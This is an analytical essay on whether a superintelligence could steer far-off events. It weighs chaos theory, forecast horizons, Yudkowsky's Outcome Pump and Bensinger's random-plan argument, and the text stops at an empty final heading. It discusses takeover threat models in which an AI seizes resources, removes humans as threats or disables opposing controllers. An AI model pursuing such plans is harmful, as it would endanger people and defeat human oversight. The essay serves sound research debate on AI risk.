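# Could a superintelligence control distant consequences? The arguments from chaos, missing knowledge and the size of the search space

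## What it would mean to control distant consequences

Some arguments about the risks of advanced AI assume that a sufficiently capable system could take a small action today and bring about a result of its choosing years later, through many intermediate causes. Critics reply that nothing in the physical world could know enough to do this. The dispute draws on physics and control engineering as much as on writing about AI. It is hard to follow partly because the two sides often have different kinds of control in mind.

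Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson describe the most extreme version in *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), written for AI Impacts, a group that researches the long-run prospects of AI. They think no intelligence could make the predictions it would require. In their story, an AI shut in a "box" carries out a plan by talking to one person. Something it says leads that person to use a slightly different tone of voice with the next human they meet. That sets off a sequence of events that no human could understand, which ends with someone building nanofactories (machines that would assemble products at the molecular scale) with the power to kill everyone.

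In a footnote to the story, they say that they found no written example of it and are relying on "oral tradition". They also concede that it is "not a crux for many people", meaning that few people's views about AI risk would change if the story turned out to be impossible. So they may be arguing against a caricature. The story is still a useful limiting case, because in it a tiny act with no follow-up produces a result that is both remote and exact.

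### Superintelligence, strong optimisers and consequence control

A superintelligence is a system with far greater cognitive ability than any human, which nonetheless obeys the laws of physics. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, work with a generous version of the idea: they grant the system as much intelligence, computing power and memory as anyone cares to imagine, and withhold only an exemption from physics. The generosity is deliberate, since any limit on such a system applies to every weaker one too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, sets the bar by comparison instead. In *Superintelligent* (2016) he requires that in every cognitive domain the system either beat all humans by a wide margin or play as well as it is possible to play. (American officials now use the word much more loosely. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump's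 safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI*, an order of September 2026 has federal agencies write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence".)

A strong optimiser, by contrast, is an idealised system that is assumed to find and carry out whatever actions best achieve its goal. The nearest concept in Yudkowsky's early writing is the "powerful optimization process" in his post *Optimization* (2008). He preferred that phrase because it avoids arguments about what counts as real intelligence, which hardly matter if a machine outputs a sequence of actions that kills everyone.

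Assuming a strong optimiser is convenient, but it takes for granted that the optimiser can find an action that works. Whether it could control the far future then depends only on whether such an action is available. Whether any physical machine could identify that action is a separate question. A superintelligence might be vastly cleverer than any human and still fall well short of a strong optimiser.

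Consequence control is the ability to make a chosen outcome much more likely than it would otherwise be. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) provides a formal setting in which an agent chooses from a set of actions, each with a probability distribution over outcomes, and a default distribution describes what happens if the agent does nothing. If $p_0$ is the probability of the chosen outcome under the default and $p_1$ is its probability given the agent's action, then control means that $p_1$ is much larger than $p_0$.

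Raising an outcome's chance from one in a million to one in two multiplies it by 500,000. Raising it from one in a trillion to one in a million multiplies it by a million, but the outcome will still almost certainly not happen. An argument that an AI could *cause* a catastrophe at will therefore has to show that $p_1$ is high as well as that the ratio is large.

### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky also proposed a way to measure how much an optimiser has achieved, first in *Optimization* and then at more length in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Take all the outcomes that could have happened and rank them by how much the optimiser wants them. Then look at the outcome that did happen, and add up the probability, with no optimiser at work, of that outcome and of everything ranked at least as high. Call the total $p$. The optimisation power, in bits, is

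$$\log_2 \frac{1}{p}$$

A fair coin lands heads half the time, so someone who makes it land heads has exerted $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit of control. Bringing about an outcome with a one-in-a-million chance takes about 20 bits, because $2^{20}$ is 1,048,576. Each additional bit corresponds to an outcome half as likely.

The measure is easy to misuse. Any particular sequence of thirty coin flips has a probability of one in $2^{30}$, so anyone who sees the sequence and then claims that a mind must have wanted it can credit that mind with 30 bits. Yudkowsky raises this case himself and answers that talk of a mind and its goals is justified only if it improves predictions of what happens next. Luck causes a similar problem. The winner of a large lottery has received an outcome worth more than 20 bits but didn't control it, since buying the ticket left $p_1$ tiny.

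Bits also do not measure effort, cleverness or danger. One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagines an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads. It would score about one bit even if it vaporised the coin and then built a sphere of machinery around a star to power its checks that the coin was gone. Another commenter compares two tasks, each with an output ten million binary digits long. Making all the digits identical scores 9,999,999 bits and takes a few lines of code, while producing a file that plays as a pleasant song scores fewer bits and is far harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only to someone who has already seen the short solution, and that human judgements of difficulty need a more complicated measure built on top of his. He accepts that nobody can calculate the figure for most real problems, and offers it as an ideal for judging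 rougher methods.

The formula also has no term for distance. A 20-bit outcome tomorrow morning counts the same as a 20-bit outcome a century from now, however many causes lie between the act and the result. The tone-of-voice story is remarkable because of that distance, which enters the formula only through $p_1$. The question is therefore how probable one act today can make a particular event in the distant future.

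### Three claims that people run together

The tone-of-voice story illustrates what may be called the *one-act claim*, that a single small act, with no later observation or correction, can fix a precise event far in the future. Engineers call acting without such feedback open-loop control. Heninger and Johnson found no written version of the story, but its central idea has defenders in writing. A reply to *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* on the forum LessWrong argues that because small differences in a chaotic system's starting state grow exponentially, anyone who knows the state and the dynamics can steer the system with "arbitrarily weak influence". The dispute is over whether anyone could know both well enough. Another participant in the exchange answered that no agent can control a system beyond its own ability to predict it.

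The *steering claim* requires less prediction. It holds that an optimiser can reach a broad goal through many steps by watching what happens and correcting its course, which engineers call feedback or closed-loop control. An enormous number of detailed histories would satisfy a broad goal, and the optimiser need not know in advance which of them will occur. Yudkowsky's *Optimization* compares billiards with chess. Predicting where the balls will stop after a shot normally requires working through every collision along the way. Yet someone playing Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, can be confident that it will win without being able to predict its moves or the final position.

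Several replies to Heninger and Johnson defend the steering claim but not the one-act claim. One commenter describes intelligence as funnelling probability in intended directions, and points out that expert pinball players try to keep the ball where they can still act on it. Another agrees that chaotic systems are steerable, but "only with ongoing intervention", because the system drifts off once the controller loses contact. The difference between ongoing steering and a single act matters for the story, in which the AI speaks once and then has no further part in events.

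The *contest claim* is that a superintelligence would defeat the humans who tried to stop it. This claim compares two parties, and neither has to be good at prediction in absolute terms. The relevant quantity is headroom, the gap between human skill at a task and the best skill physically possible. AI Impacts illustrates it with games. Tic-tac-toe has almost no headroom, because most people learn as children how to force a draw. Chess has plenty, and machines have filled some of it since 1997 by outplaying the best humans. In pinball, nobody can plan the next shot once the ball has bounced more than a few times, so a machine would have to win by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table. Headroom can therefore be small because a task is easy or because it is impossible, and Heninger and Johnson are interested in the impossible tasks.

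How much room there is to outperform humans also depends on what counts as part of the task. Yudkowsky notes that a superintelligence could not beat a competent tic-tac-toe player on the board, but might sabotage the player in a real game it badly wanted to win. A room with a person in it is a rich domain, meaning that its options are too numerous and irregular for humans to survey.

One of these claims can be true when another is false. An AI might be unable to arrange distant events with a single remark and still outmaneuver every human institution week by week. One critic of Heninger and Johnson objected on these grounds that they had merged two subjects. He said he believed both that there is ample room for AI to surpass humans and that prediction has limits. His example was an AI that imitates ten trillion unusually clever and conscientious people, working together at a hundred times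 human speed. It would far outmatch humanity even though it could not predict next year's weather.

An agent that steers well can still lose to opponents. A thermostat steers very well when nobody is fighting over the temperature, but human opponents also watch what happens and correct for it. One LessWrong commenter argues that controllers with tighter feedback loops can cancel out a cleverer agent's interventions with much less intelligence than it took to plan them, unless the agent disables those controllers first.

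### Laplace's intelligence

Heninger and Johnson trace the belief in nearly unlimited predictive power to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, English translation 1902), he imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces in nature and the position of everything in it at one instant, and could analyse all of this information. For this intelligence, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain", and it would see the future as plainly as the past. Laplace was thinking of astronomy, where Halley had predicted that the comet of 1682 would return around the end of 1758, and Clairaut had then worked out how Jupiter and Saturn would delay it. Laplace thought the same regularity must hold everywhere. He argued that a molecule of air follows a path as certain as a planet's, and that only human ignorance makes the two look different.

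Control requires more than the prediction Laplace described. His intelligence contemplates one future, whereas an optimiser has to compare the futures that would follow from each action open to it, choose an action, and have the means to carry it out. The optimiser and its instruments are also part of the physical world it is trying to compute. Laplace thought the human mind would always remain "infinitely removed" from the intelligence he imagined.

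A few pages later in the same essay, Laplace imagines a report that passes through twenty witnesses in turn, each of whom transmits it correctly with probability 9/10. The chance that it arrives intact is $0.9^{20}$, or about 0.12. He compared the effect to looking at an object through more and more panes of glass. A plan that needs twenty things to happen in order, each with a 90% chance given the ones before, has the same chance of succeeding.

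But the arithmetic holds only if nobody repairs a broken link. If the planner can notice each failure and retry once, again with a 90% chance of success, every link holds 99% of the time and the whole chain about 82% of the time. The lower figure, without repairs, applies to the one-act claim. Steering might achieve something like the higher one, though real failures are seldom so independent or so easy to notice.

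### What each side has to show

A defender of the one-act claim must show that the AI could pick out a remark that would lead to the catastrophe from the countless similar remarks that lead elsewhere, using only what it could have measured and computed before speaking. Such a remark may exist, but its existence alone doesn't establish the claim. A critic must show that every route open to the AI has some link where uncertainty grows too large for any possible measurement to overcome. Heninger and Johnson think chaos creates such links at various points in any chain of this kind.

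That would not settle the steering claim. A defender of that claim has to show that the optimiser will keep observing and acting, and that its corrections can keep up with the disturbances. A critic has to show that the optimiser cannot reach the goal, not just that nobody can foresee the path to it.

*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence*, which defends the contest claim, gives the most explicit statement of what a critic must show. The critic must establish that humanity has already found nearly all the predictable structure in the world, using an argument that would not equally prove human planning impossible. The post's author sees no principled reason to expect that so little is left to find. Defenders, in turn, must show that there is room to surpass humans in the skills that would decide a conflict with them, not only in chess or mathematics. Heninger and Johnson suspect that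 there is no such room in predicting individual people.

Those who think a superintelligence could control distant consequences often add that, with so many possible plans, one of them must work. Even if they are right, a physical system would still have to find that plan. The Outcome Pump, an imaginary device that delivers whatever outcome its owner specifies, leaves out this search.

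## The Outcome Pump and the random-plan argument

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) introduces the Outcome Pump, a pocket device containing a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. For example, the owner points the Pump's sensors at a coin, sets it to reset time until they register heads, and flips the coin. The owner only ever sees heads. According to the physicists in the story, a future containing a reset is inconsistent and so never happens.

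The Outcome Pump is a time machine that brings about whatever its owner specifies by some physically possible route, unless the outcome is so unlikely that the machine breaks down first.

### How the Pump changes probabilities

The owner can also give each outcome its own chance of triggering a reset. Let $p(x)$ be the ordinary probability of outcome $x$, and $r(x)$ the chance that time resets if $x$ occurs. Yudkowsky gives no formula, but his description implies that the owner will experience $x$ with probability

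$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\,(1 - r(x))}{\sum_y p(y)\,(1 - r(y))}$$

In his example, heads has a 99% chance of a reset and tails a 1% chance. Heads therefore survives one time in a hundred and tails 99 times in a hundred, so the odds move from even to 99:1 in favour of tails.

He also imagines a mysterious machine that spits out money. A $10 payment has a 99.999999% chance of a reset and a $100 payment has a 99.99999% chance, so the larger payment is ten times as likely to avoid one. If the machine ordinarily paid $10 a thousand times as often as $100, the owner would still be a hundred times as likely to get $10. The Pump reweights the ordinary probabilities of outcomes, so a weak setting can leave a common outcome more likely than the preferred one.

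The breakdown rule puts a ceiling on all this. Suppose that on any run the wish comes true with probability $p$, the device breaks with probability $f$, and otherwise time resets. The wish then arrives before the breakdown with probability

$$\frac{p}{p+f}$$

If $f$ is one in a billion, a one-in-a-million wish comes true 99.9% of the time, and a one-in-a-trillion wish about 0.1% of the time. A Pump this reliable can exert at most about 30 bits of optimisation power.

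Yudkowsky's main example is a burning building with the Pump owner's mother trapped inside. The owner is outside in a wheelchair. The Pump doesn't accept English, so the owner holds up a photograph of the mother, uses the device's pattern matching to pick out her body, and makes a reset less likely the farther she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. The Pump has a Regret Button, and any future in which the owner presses it is almost certain to be reset, but a flaming beam crushes the owner as they reach for it. If the owner forbids explosions, the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck, which also gets her out of the building.

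### Selecting on what happens and selecting on what a model predicts

Nobody in the story foresees the explosion. The owner hasn't thought of the gas main, and the Pump has no model of gas, buildings or people. It needs only a sensor that can detect the outcome once it has occurred.

A real agent has to choose an action before it can see the outcome. For each action $a$, it uses its model of the world to estimate the probability $\hat p(E \mid a)$ that the desired event $E$ will follow, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. Its actual chance of success is the true probability $p(E \mid a)$ for that action. The Pump doesn't need an estimate, because it filters whole histories by how they turned out.

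A lottery shows how much this matters. There are 13,983,816 ways to choose six numbers from 49, and one of them will match the draw. Someone with a good enough Pump can buy any ticket and reset until it wins. Without a Pump, even unlimited intelligence wouldn't help them choose the winning combination, because before a fair draw every combination has the same estimated chance. Knowing that one of them will win doesn't help either. The AI in the tone-of-voice story is in the same position as someone without a Pump, except to the extent that its model can distinguish the fatal remark from the harmless ones.

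Distance doesn't affect the Pump either. A wish about the year 2100 works just like a wish about a coin, provided that the outcome isn't too improbable and the sensor lasts that long. Chaos amplifies small differences, which is the problem for an agent that has to predict, but it helps the Pump by producing a wide variety of histories to select from. Something has to differ between runs in the first place, such as the result of a quantum event. As a commenter on the essay pointed out, the machine is impossible in a classical universe, because if the laws of physics are deterministic and a reset restores exactly the same state, every run repeats the one before.

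Some real processes do select on actual outcomes. A burglar who tries every code on a safe can open it without any idea which code is right. Natural selection works in a similar way. Gyges explains in *Counting Arguments and AI* that random mutation adds noise, and information accumulates as some mutations spread and others die out.

Trial and error of this kind is a crude version of an Outcome Pump. An outcome with probability $p$ on each attempt takes about $1/p$ attempts on average, and the failures really happen, so the searcher has to survive them. The situation must also be repeatable, like a safe that stays the same after a wrong code. A conversation with a guard changes after a failed attempt, and nobody can run the next fifty years twice. An agent can simulate those years as often as it likes and discard the bad runs, but it is then selecting on its model's output, so any error in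 the model carries over into the choice.

### Objections to the Pump

One commenter tried to work out which futures the Pump would sample from and concluded that it is magic. Another designed a version without time travel. It has sensors, a source of quantum noise, an AI that judges whether the wish has come true, and a bomb that destroys the world if the AI judges that it hasn't. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a quantum event occurs in some branch of reality, so the only survivors would be in branches where the AI judged that the wish came true.

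This device needs no foresight, but it's doubtful that it controls anything. The wished-for event happens in as many branches as before, and the machine has only destroyed the others. Its designer also says that it becomes unreliable once the event is about as improbable as a faulty sensor reading. The formula above applies again, with $f$ as the chance of a false report, so an owner who wishes for something far less likely than a sensor fault will usually get a sensor fault instead.

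A reader objected in 2007 that nobody would develop a technology whose effects its users could not foresee or control. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful enough Pump could produce a more powerful one, and so on, until trial and error could no longer keep the process in check. But by his own breakdown rule, a Pump could produce a better one only if it could reach that outcome before failing, and he does not say in the story how improbable a better Pump is.

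One commenter makes a more technical objection from base rates, arguing that the explosion is the wrong ending because fire crews rescue people from burning buildings far more often than explosions fling people out of them. Suppose a fire crew would ordinarily get the mother more than 100 metres away within 20 minutes one time in ten, and an explosion would do so one time in a million. If the pump accepts any future in which she is that far away after 20 minutes, a rescue is still 100,000 times more likely than an explosion. An explosion becomes the likelier result only if the pump's settings let futures with an explosion survive more than 100,000 times as often as futures with a rescue. In Yudkowsky's story, the owner sets the pump to reward distance without limit, which would have that effect if the reward rose steeply enough. So would requiring her to be 100 metres away in five seconds,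 which no fire crew could manage.

The replies to this objection focused on the odds the Pump samples from. Physics sets those odds at the moment the owner presses Enter, and they may be very different from what a person would expect. If no fire crew is nearby, an early arrival may be very unlikely. One participant thought that tiny local changes in temperature might set off an explosion more easily, and remarked that the device has "omniscient levels of consequence-control". Others thought it more likely that a sensor would fail, or that small disturbances would change a firefighter's mind. Nobody in the exchange had a way to calculate which of these would happen.

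One proposed fix is to give the wish a random fallback. In one commenter's version, the resets stop when the owner types a password to show satisfaction with the outcome, or when a random source fires. Suppose the source has a one-in-a-million chance of firing on each run. A rescue with a one-in-ten chance will nearly always come first. If only a one-in-a-billion accident could get the password typed, such as a stroke that made the owner enter it by mistake, the random source would fire first about 999 times in 1,000. The mother would then probably not be rescued, but nothing very bizarre would have happened either. The fallback makes the Pump safer by deliberately reducing its power to bring about unlikely outcomes.

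Yudkowsky doesn't think criticism of the device affects his point. In a note added in May 2024, he says that the example isn't about an AI and that the essay is about the complexity of human values. In a longer reply in the comments, he explains that he is asking how much information a system's preferences must contain before it will deliver what someone wants, "given unlimited or rather extremely large amounts of power". The essay therefore assumes control over consequences, so it isn't evidence that an AI could have such control.

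### The random-plan argument

A later thought experiment uses a random plan instead of a time machine. Rob Bensinger describes it in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky helped to found. It starts with every plan that anyone could write in some existing formal language, weighted by length, and keeps only those that would achieve a superhumanly ambitious technological goal, such as fast whole-brain emulation (software that reproduces the workings of a human brain at high speed). Someone then draws one of these plans at random and, knowing nothing else about it, presses a button that executes it. Bensinger expects this to kill all humans "with very high probability".

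Bensinger allows that some successful plans are harmless, but thinks that the vast majority are not. He argues that the goal is so hard that reaching it usually requires enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things. A plan is also more likely to succeed if it includes steps to gather resources and remove threats. Such steps are useful for almost any goal, which writers on AI risk call instrumental convergence. Human bodies, and the food, water and air they need, are resources. Humans are also a threat to the plan, since they might build a rival AI.

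If $S$ is the set of plans that succeed and $L$ the set that kill everyone, his claim is that

$$P(L \mid S) \approx 1$$

The argument does not include a value for $P(S)$, the chance that a plan drawn at random from the whole collection would work. That chance must be tiny, because almost everything that could be written down is gibberish or useless. Getting the plan that Bensinger describes requires removing the failures first, and doing that without a model of the world would take something like an Outcome Pump.

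It also matters what counts as success. A plan might have to work in most of the ways that events could go, or only in the way that they will in fact go. Under the weaker condition, suppose that each extra binary digit in a plan halves its weight. (Bensinger says only that length sets the weights.) Suppose also that one in a trillion short, arbitrary plans would happen to lead to whole-brain emulation, while every reliable plan must begin with the same 1,000 binary digits of instructions. The reliable plans would then have a combined weight of about one in $10^{301}$, and a plan drawn at random from the successful ones would almost certainly be a fluke.

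A fluke of this kind resembles the tone-of-voice story, in that a small act works because circumstances happen to be right. Bensinger's reasons for expecting everyone to die are much weaker here, because a plan that succeeds by fluke doesn't need the extra resources that make other plans more likely to succeed.

His reasons fit much better if the plan has to be reliable. But a reliable plan to do something this hard would need instructions for observing the results of its steps and responding to them, so it can't be a fixed list. On its most plausible reading, the random-plan argument therefore depends on the steering claim and doesn't support the one-act claim.

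A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Bensinger's post doesn't see why lethal plans should dominate just because the draw is limited to plans that succeed. A complete plan for taking over the world might be longer than a modest plan that also works, so weighting by length would make it less likely to be drawn. The commenter suspects that the argument rests on an unstated assumption that the system maximises its probability of success. A system that stopped at the first plan that seemed good enough might never reach the lethal ones. This criticism of the argument as stated seems right to me, though it doesn't show that modest plans that work exist.

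Bensinger introduces the argument to correct what he calls the misconception that advanced AI is dangerous because of something murky about agents or self-awareness. Richard Ngo, another writer on AI risk, objected that agents trying to achieve goals were exactly what worried him. A participant in the LessWrong discussion defended Bensinger's emphasis, arguing that instrumental convergence is a property of the problems, whoever or whatever is solving them. Both views can be right. A plan that works by seizing resources is dangerous whoever carries it out, but a written plan does nothing on its own, and the chance of having one that works depends on the system that searches for it.

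### Does a random draw say anything about real systems?

A program drawn at random from all possible programs would almost certainly crash, but that is little evidence that a spreadsheet people have written and tested will crash. Gyges makes this kind of objection to a family of arguments about AI, comparing them to the creationist argument that evolution could never have found a working protein because only a tiny fraction of possible proteins function. That argument assumes that a working protein has to appear all at once. In fact, things that work tend to resemble other things that work. The proteins for seeing red and green are about 96% similar, so getting one from the other is far easier than getting either from nothing.

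Gyges thinks MIRI makes the same mistake about minds in its case for doom, when it argues that the AI people build will be bad for humans because most possible minds would be. This criticism doesn't quite apply to the thought experiment about plans, because Bensinger assumes a random draw for the sake of argument and doesn't predict one. But it is relevant to his next claim, that machine learning is heading towards systems that are more like a randomly drawn plan, in the respects that matter, than like anything a civilisation of brilliant humans would devise.

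Quintin Pope, a critic of MIRI's arguments, replied that training doesn't work like that. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts a network's numerical parameters to reduce its errors, and Pope denied that this amounts to picking at random from all the settings that perform well. Another participant answered that training is still random sampling, but with a different bias, because it favours some kinds of solution over others. Pope's side made the good point that one can describe *any* process for generating plans as a random draw with some bias. Calling the process random doesn't help anyone predict the plans until someone specifies the bias and shows how it differs from the one that shapes human plans.

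One of Bensinger's defenders suggested restating the argument along those lines. In this version, human plans come from a distribution shaped by human biology and culture. Large neural networks lack much of that background, so their plans will differ from human plans more than any two people's plans differ from each other. This argument is more modest and easier to defend. Critics answer that networks trained on enormous amounts of human writing pick up much of that background. Whether they do is an empirical question that counting possible plans can't settle.

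Bensinger concedes in a footnote that neither of his two pictures is "a particularly good approximation for ML systems". He argues there that people feel safe about plans because the plans they know are weak or come from human brains, and that AI systems won't stay weak indefinitely. This is a reasonable warning against judging an AI's plans by human ones, but it is a much weaker claim than saying the AI's plans will resemble a random draw.

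### What each can show about consequence control

The Pump shows what control without knowledge would look like. In a world with enough randomness, a device that could filter finished histories would make remote and exact outcomes routine, up to a limit set by its own chance of failing. The story also shows that specifying an outcome leaves the route open, possibly to one that nobody considered. It is no evidence that a physical system could do the same by thinking hard, because the Pump rejects histories after they have finished, which a thinker cannot do. Using the Pump as a model of a superintelligence requires a separate argument that the system's predictions would be accurate enough to replace the resets.

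The random-plan argument supports a conditional claim. If a system has found a reliable plan for something enormously difficult, the fact that the plan works is no reason to think it safe. The chance that a system produces a plan that both works and kills everyone is

$$P(S) \times P(L \mid S)$$

where the probabilities now refer to the plans that this particular system would produce. Bensinger's argument concerns the second factor, and the debate about chaos and missing knowledge concerns the first. If 95% of the working plans were lethal but the system had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a working plan, the product would be slightly under one in a thousand.

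This product leaves out plans that fail. A system pursuing whole-brain emulation might gather resources and disable its opponents, then misjudge a later step and never build the emulation. People could still die in the early stages. So even if no AI could reliably reach a distant goal, letting one try might be harmful.

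## How chaos limits prediction

Without an Outcome Pump, a planner has to rely on predictions, and in many physical systems those predictions become less accurate at a calculable rate. Chaos is behaviour in which small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. A chaotic system can still follow exact rules with no randomness, so two copies that began in precisely the same state would have the same future, but nobody ever knows the starting state precisely.

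Exponential growth alone doesn't make a system chaotic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) gives the example of a rule that multiplies a number by 1.1 at every step. Two nearby numbers move apart exponentially, but both run off towards infinity, so it's clear where they are going. A chaotic system also folds its paths back into a limited region, so paths that have separated keep mixing with others.

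### The forecast horizon

Let $\delta_0$ be the error in someone's knowledge of the starting state. After a time $t$ the error has grown to roughly

$$\delta(t) \approx \delta_0\, e^{\lambda t}$$

where $\lambda$ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which small differences grow. A positive $\lambda$ means that nearby paths separate. The growth can't continue forever in a system confined to a limited region, because two paths can only get so far apart.

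Now suppose that a forecast is useful until its error reaches some tolerated size $\Delta$. Setting $\delta(T) = \Delta$ and solving for $T$ gives

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda} \ln \frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

If $\Delta$ is as large as the system's ordinary variation, then $T$ is the forecast horizon, the time after which a forecast is no better than a long-run average. The Lyapunov time, $1/\lambda$, is the time in which an error grows by a factor of about 2.7.

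The forecast horizon grows only with the logarithm of measurement accuracy. Instruments that are $k$ times more accurate lengthen the horizon by $(\ln k)/\lambda$, however long it was before. If errors double every day, a thousandfold improvement adds ten days and a millionfold improvement adds twenty. Adding a full year would require instruments about $10^{110}$ times more accurate.

The formula is an approximation, and it makes prediction look easier than it is because it assumes that the forecaster's model is perfect. Real models leave things out, and real computers round their numbers. The formula also uses an average rate of error growth, but the actual rate can vary greatly. The climate physicist Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, illustrates this using a simple set of equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963. A small ring of starting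 states in one region of the system doesn't spread at all for a while, but a ring started elsewhere soon scatters so widely that prediction is hopeless.

A chaotic system can still be predicted for a limited time. Gilpin (2023) compared 24 forecasting methods on 135 chaotic systems with few variables and found that large machine-learning models could predict them accurately for up to two dozen Lyapunov times. Over 24 Lyapunov times, an error grows about 26-billion-fold, so a forecast that long needs starting data accurate to about ten digits. That precision is available in computer simulations but seldom in field measurements.

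### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) works through a case simple enough to do by hand. He ignores most of the table and keeps three round discs near the top, each of radius $R$ and separated from the others by a gap of at least $L$. He assumes no friction, no slope and perfect bounces. The player wants to keep the ball bouncing between the discs for as long as possible.

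Suppose the ball is heading for a point a distance $b$ off the centre of a disc. It strikes the surface at an angle $\theta$, where $b = R\sin\theta$. A small error $db$ in the ball's path therefore changes the angle by

$$d\theta = \frac{db}{R\cos\theta}$$

Because the ball reflects, its outgoing direction changes by twice that amount. By the time the ball reaches the next disc, the true and predicted paths are at least $2L\,d\theta$ apart. Since $\cos\theta$ is never more than 1, the new error is at least $2L/R$ times the old one.

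With $R = 2$ cm and $L = 5$ cm, the error grows at least fivefold at each bounce. After twelve bounces, an error the size of an atom, $10^{-10}$ metres, grows to at least $5^{12} \times 10^{-10}$ metres, or about 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disc, so the ball may miss a disc it was predicted to hit dead centre.

The horizon formula shows that greater precision extends prediction only slightly. If an error of 2 cm is tolerable, a player who knows the ball's position to a millimetre can predict about two bounces. Knowing it to a thousandth of a millimetre allows about six, and knowing it to the width of an atom, which is ten million times more precise than a millimetre, allows about twelve.

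More thinking wouldn't improve the prediction, because the geometry is already easy. Heninger allows that a superintelligence might beat humans at predicting eight bounces by designing better cameras or machining the parts more precisely. By the same arithmetic, predicting eight bounces would require knowing the ball's position to about 50 millionths of a millimetre.

He goes too far, though, when he says that quantum mechanics prevents anyone from fixing the ball's position more finely than an atom's width. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle does impose a trade-off between precision in position and in velocity, but it is very small for something as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, it starts to matter at around $10^{-17}$ metres, and that precision would be enough to predict about 22 bounces. An atom's width makes more sense as a practical limit, because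 the ball and the discs are made of jiggling atoms and have no perfectly smooth surface at that scale. One commenter on the essay asked sarcastically whether 13 bounces would have proved that there was no limit. The exact number hardly matters, because measuring the position another ten million times more precisely would add only ten bounces.

### The same arithmetic in two other systems

Guinn (2020), in *Limits of the Technological Singularity*, a paper for the FLAIRS conference on artificial intelligence, ran similar calculations and drew a much bolder conclusion from them. His simplest system is a one-line recurrence,

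$$x_t = x_{t-1}^2 - 1.9$$

which starts at $x_0 = 0.5$ and never settles into a repeating pattern. He treats $x$ as the position of an object in metres and each step as a second. He then makes the starting position slightly wrong and records when the prediction is off by more than 50%.

With an initial error of $10^{-10}$ metres, the prediction lasts 49 steps. Making the measurement a million times more accurate extends this to 74. Even at the Planck length, about $10^{-35}$ metres, below which Guinn takes measurement to be impossible, the prediction lasts only about 154 steps, 3.14 times the original 49. Both improvements imply a Lyapunov exponent of about 0.55 per step, so each extra correct decimal place adds about four steps, however many places the forecaster already has.

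Guinn repeated the exercise for an example of the three-body problem, in which three objects attract one another by gravity. The horizon was 1,865 seconds with an error of $10^{-10}$ metres and 10,394 seconds with an error of $10^{-35}$ metres, so 25 more decimal places of accuracy extended it by less than two and a half hours.

He argues that the main purpose of cognition is to predict the future and plan for it. If exponentially more knowledge gives only linearly more foresight, he reasons, then a machine with millions of times our cognitive capacity would be only modestly better than we are at controlling what happens. (He supports this with a separate experiment on chess, which concerns search and not chaos.)

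This inference depends on how long the system's Lyapunov time is, because a few extra Lyapunov times may be a few seconds or a geological age. AI Impacts notes that the slow flow of rock in the Earth's mantle may be chaotic, but thinks its Lyapunov time is unlikely to be under 100,000 years, so chaos there doesn't limit any predictions that people care about. Guinn also concedes that a small lead can be very valuable. He says a machine that could predict the stock market five seconds further ahead than its rivals could dominate trading. This fits poorly with his view that such machines are unlikely to vastly outperform us.

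### Lorenz's argument for a fixed limit

In the horizon formula, each halving of the initial error gains the forecaster the same amount of time, so in principle the horizon has no maximum. In 1969 Lorenz argued that the atmosphere is harder to predict than this formula implies. In the abstract, which Palmer quotes, he proposed that in some fluids two nearly identical states become as different as two randomly chosen ones within a finite time, "which cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error".

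Lorenz's reason was that the atmosphere has motions of many sizes. Errors in forecasting the position and intensity of a large storm system double about every three days. Errors in forecasting individual clouds double faster, and errors in forecasting the small eddies inside the clouds double faster still. All these motions affect one another, so an error in forecasting the eddies eventually causes an error in forecasting the storm.

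Palmer explains the consequence with an example. A computer model of the weather divides the atmosphere into boxes, and in the best global models these are around 10 km wide. Anything smaller is invisible to the model. Suppose that observations are perfect and the model gives good forecasts for seven days. Halving the width of the boxes lets the model see smaller features, but if errors in those features grow twice as fast, the improvement adds only three and a half days. The next halving adds half of that, or one and three-quarter days. However many times the boxes are halved, the total can't exceed

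$$7 \times \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{8} + \dots\right) = 14 \text{ days}$$

The ratio of one half is only an illustration. If each halving added $r$ times as much as the one before, the limit would be $7/(1-r)$ days, so a ratio of 0.8 would give five weeks. Any ratio below one gives a fixed limit, but its length depends heavily on which ratio is right.

Palmer calls this the "real butterfly effect", to distinguish it from the ordinary chaos of the 1963 equations, where a smaller initial error always gives a longer forecast. He wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether it was a rigorous property of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. The support for it comes from a physical argument and simulations.

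*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar two-week limit on weather prediction to a 1966 report, in which errors in an early atmospheric model doubled every five days. More recent estimates are similar. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues found that cutting the initial error in today's forecasts to a tenth would extend useful skill in the middle latitudes to about 15 days. Other groups compared pairs of nearly identical simulations and got slightly longer limits, about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. All these figures come from physics-based models, so their accuracy depends on how well those models represent the spread of small errors.

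### What machine-learning weather models suggest

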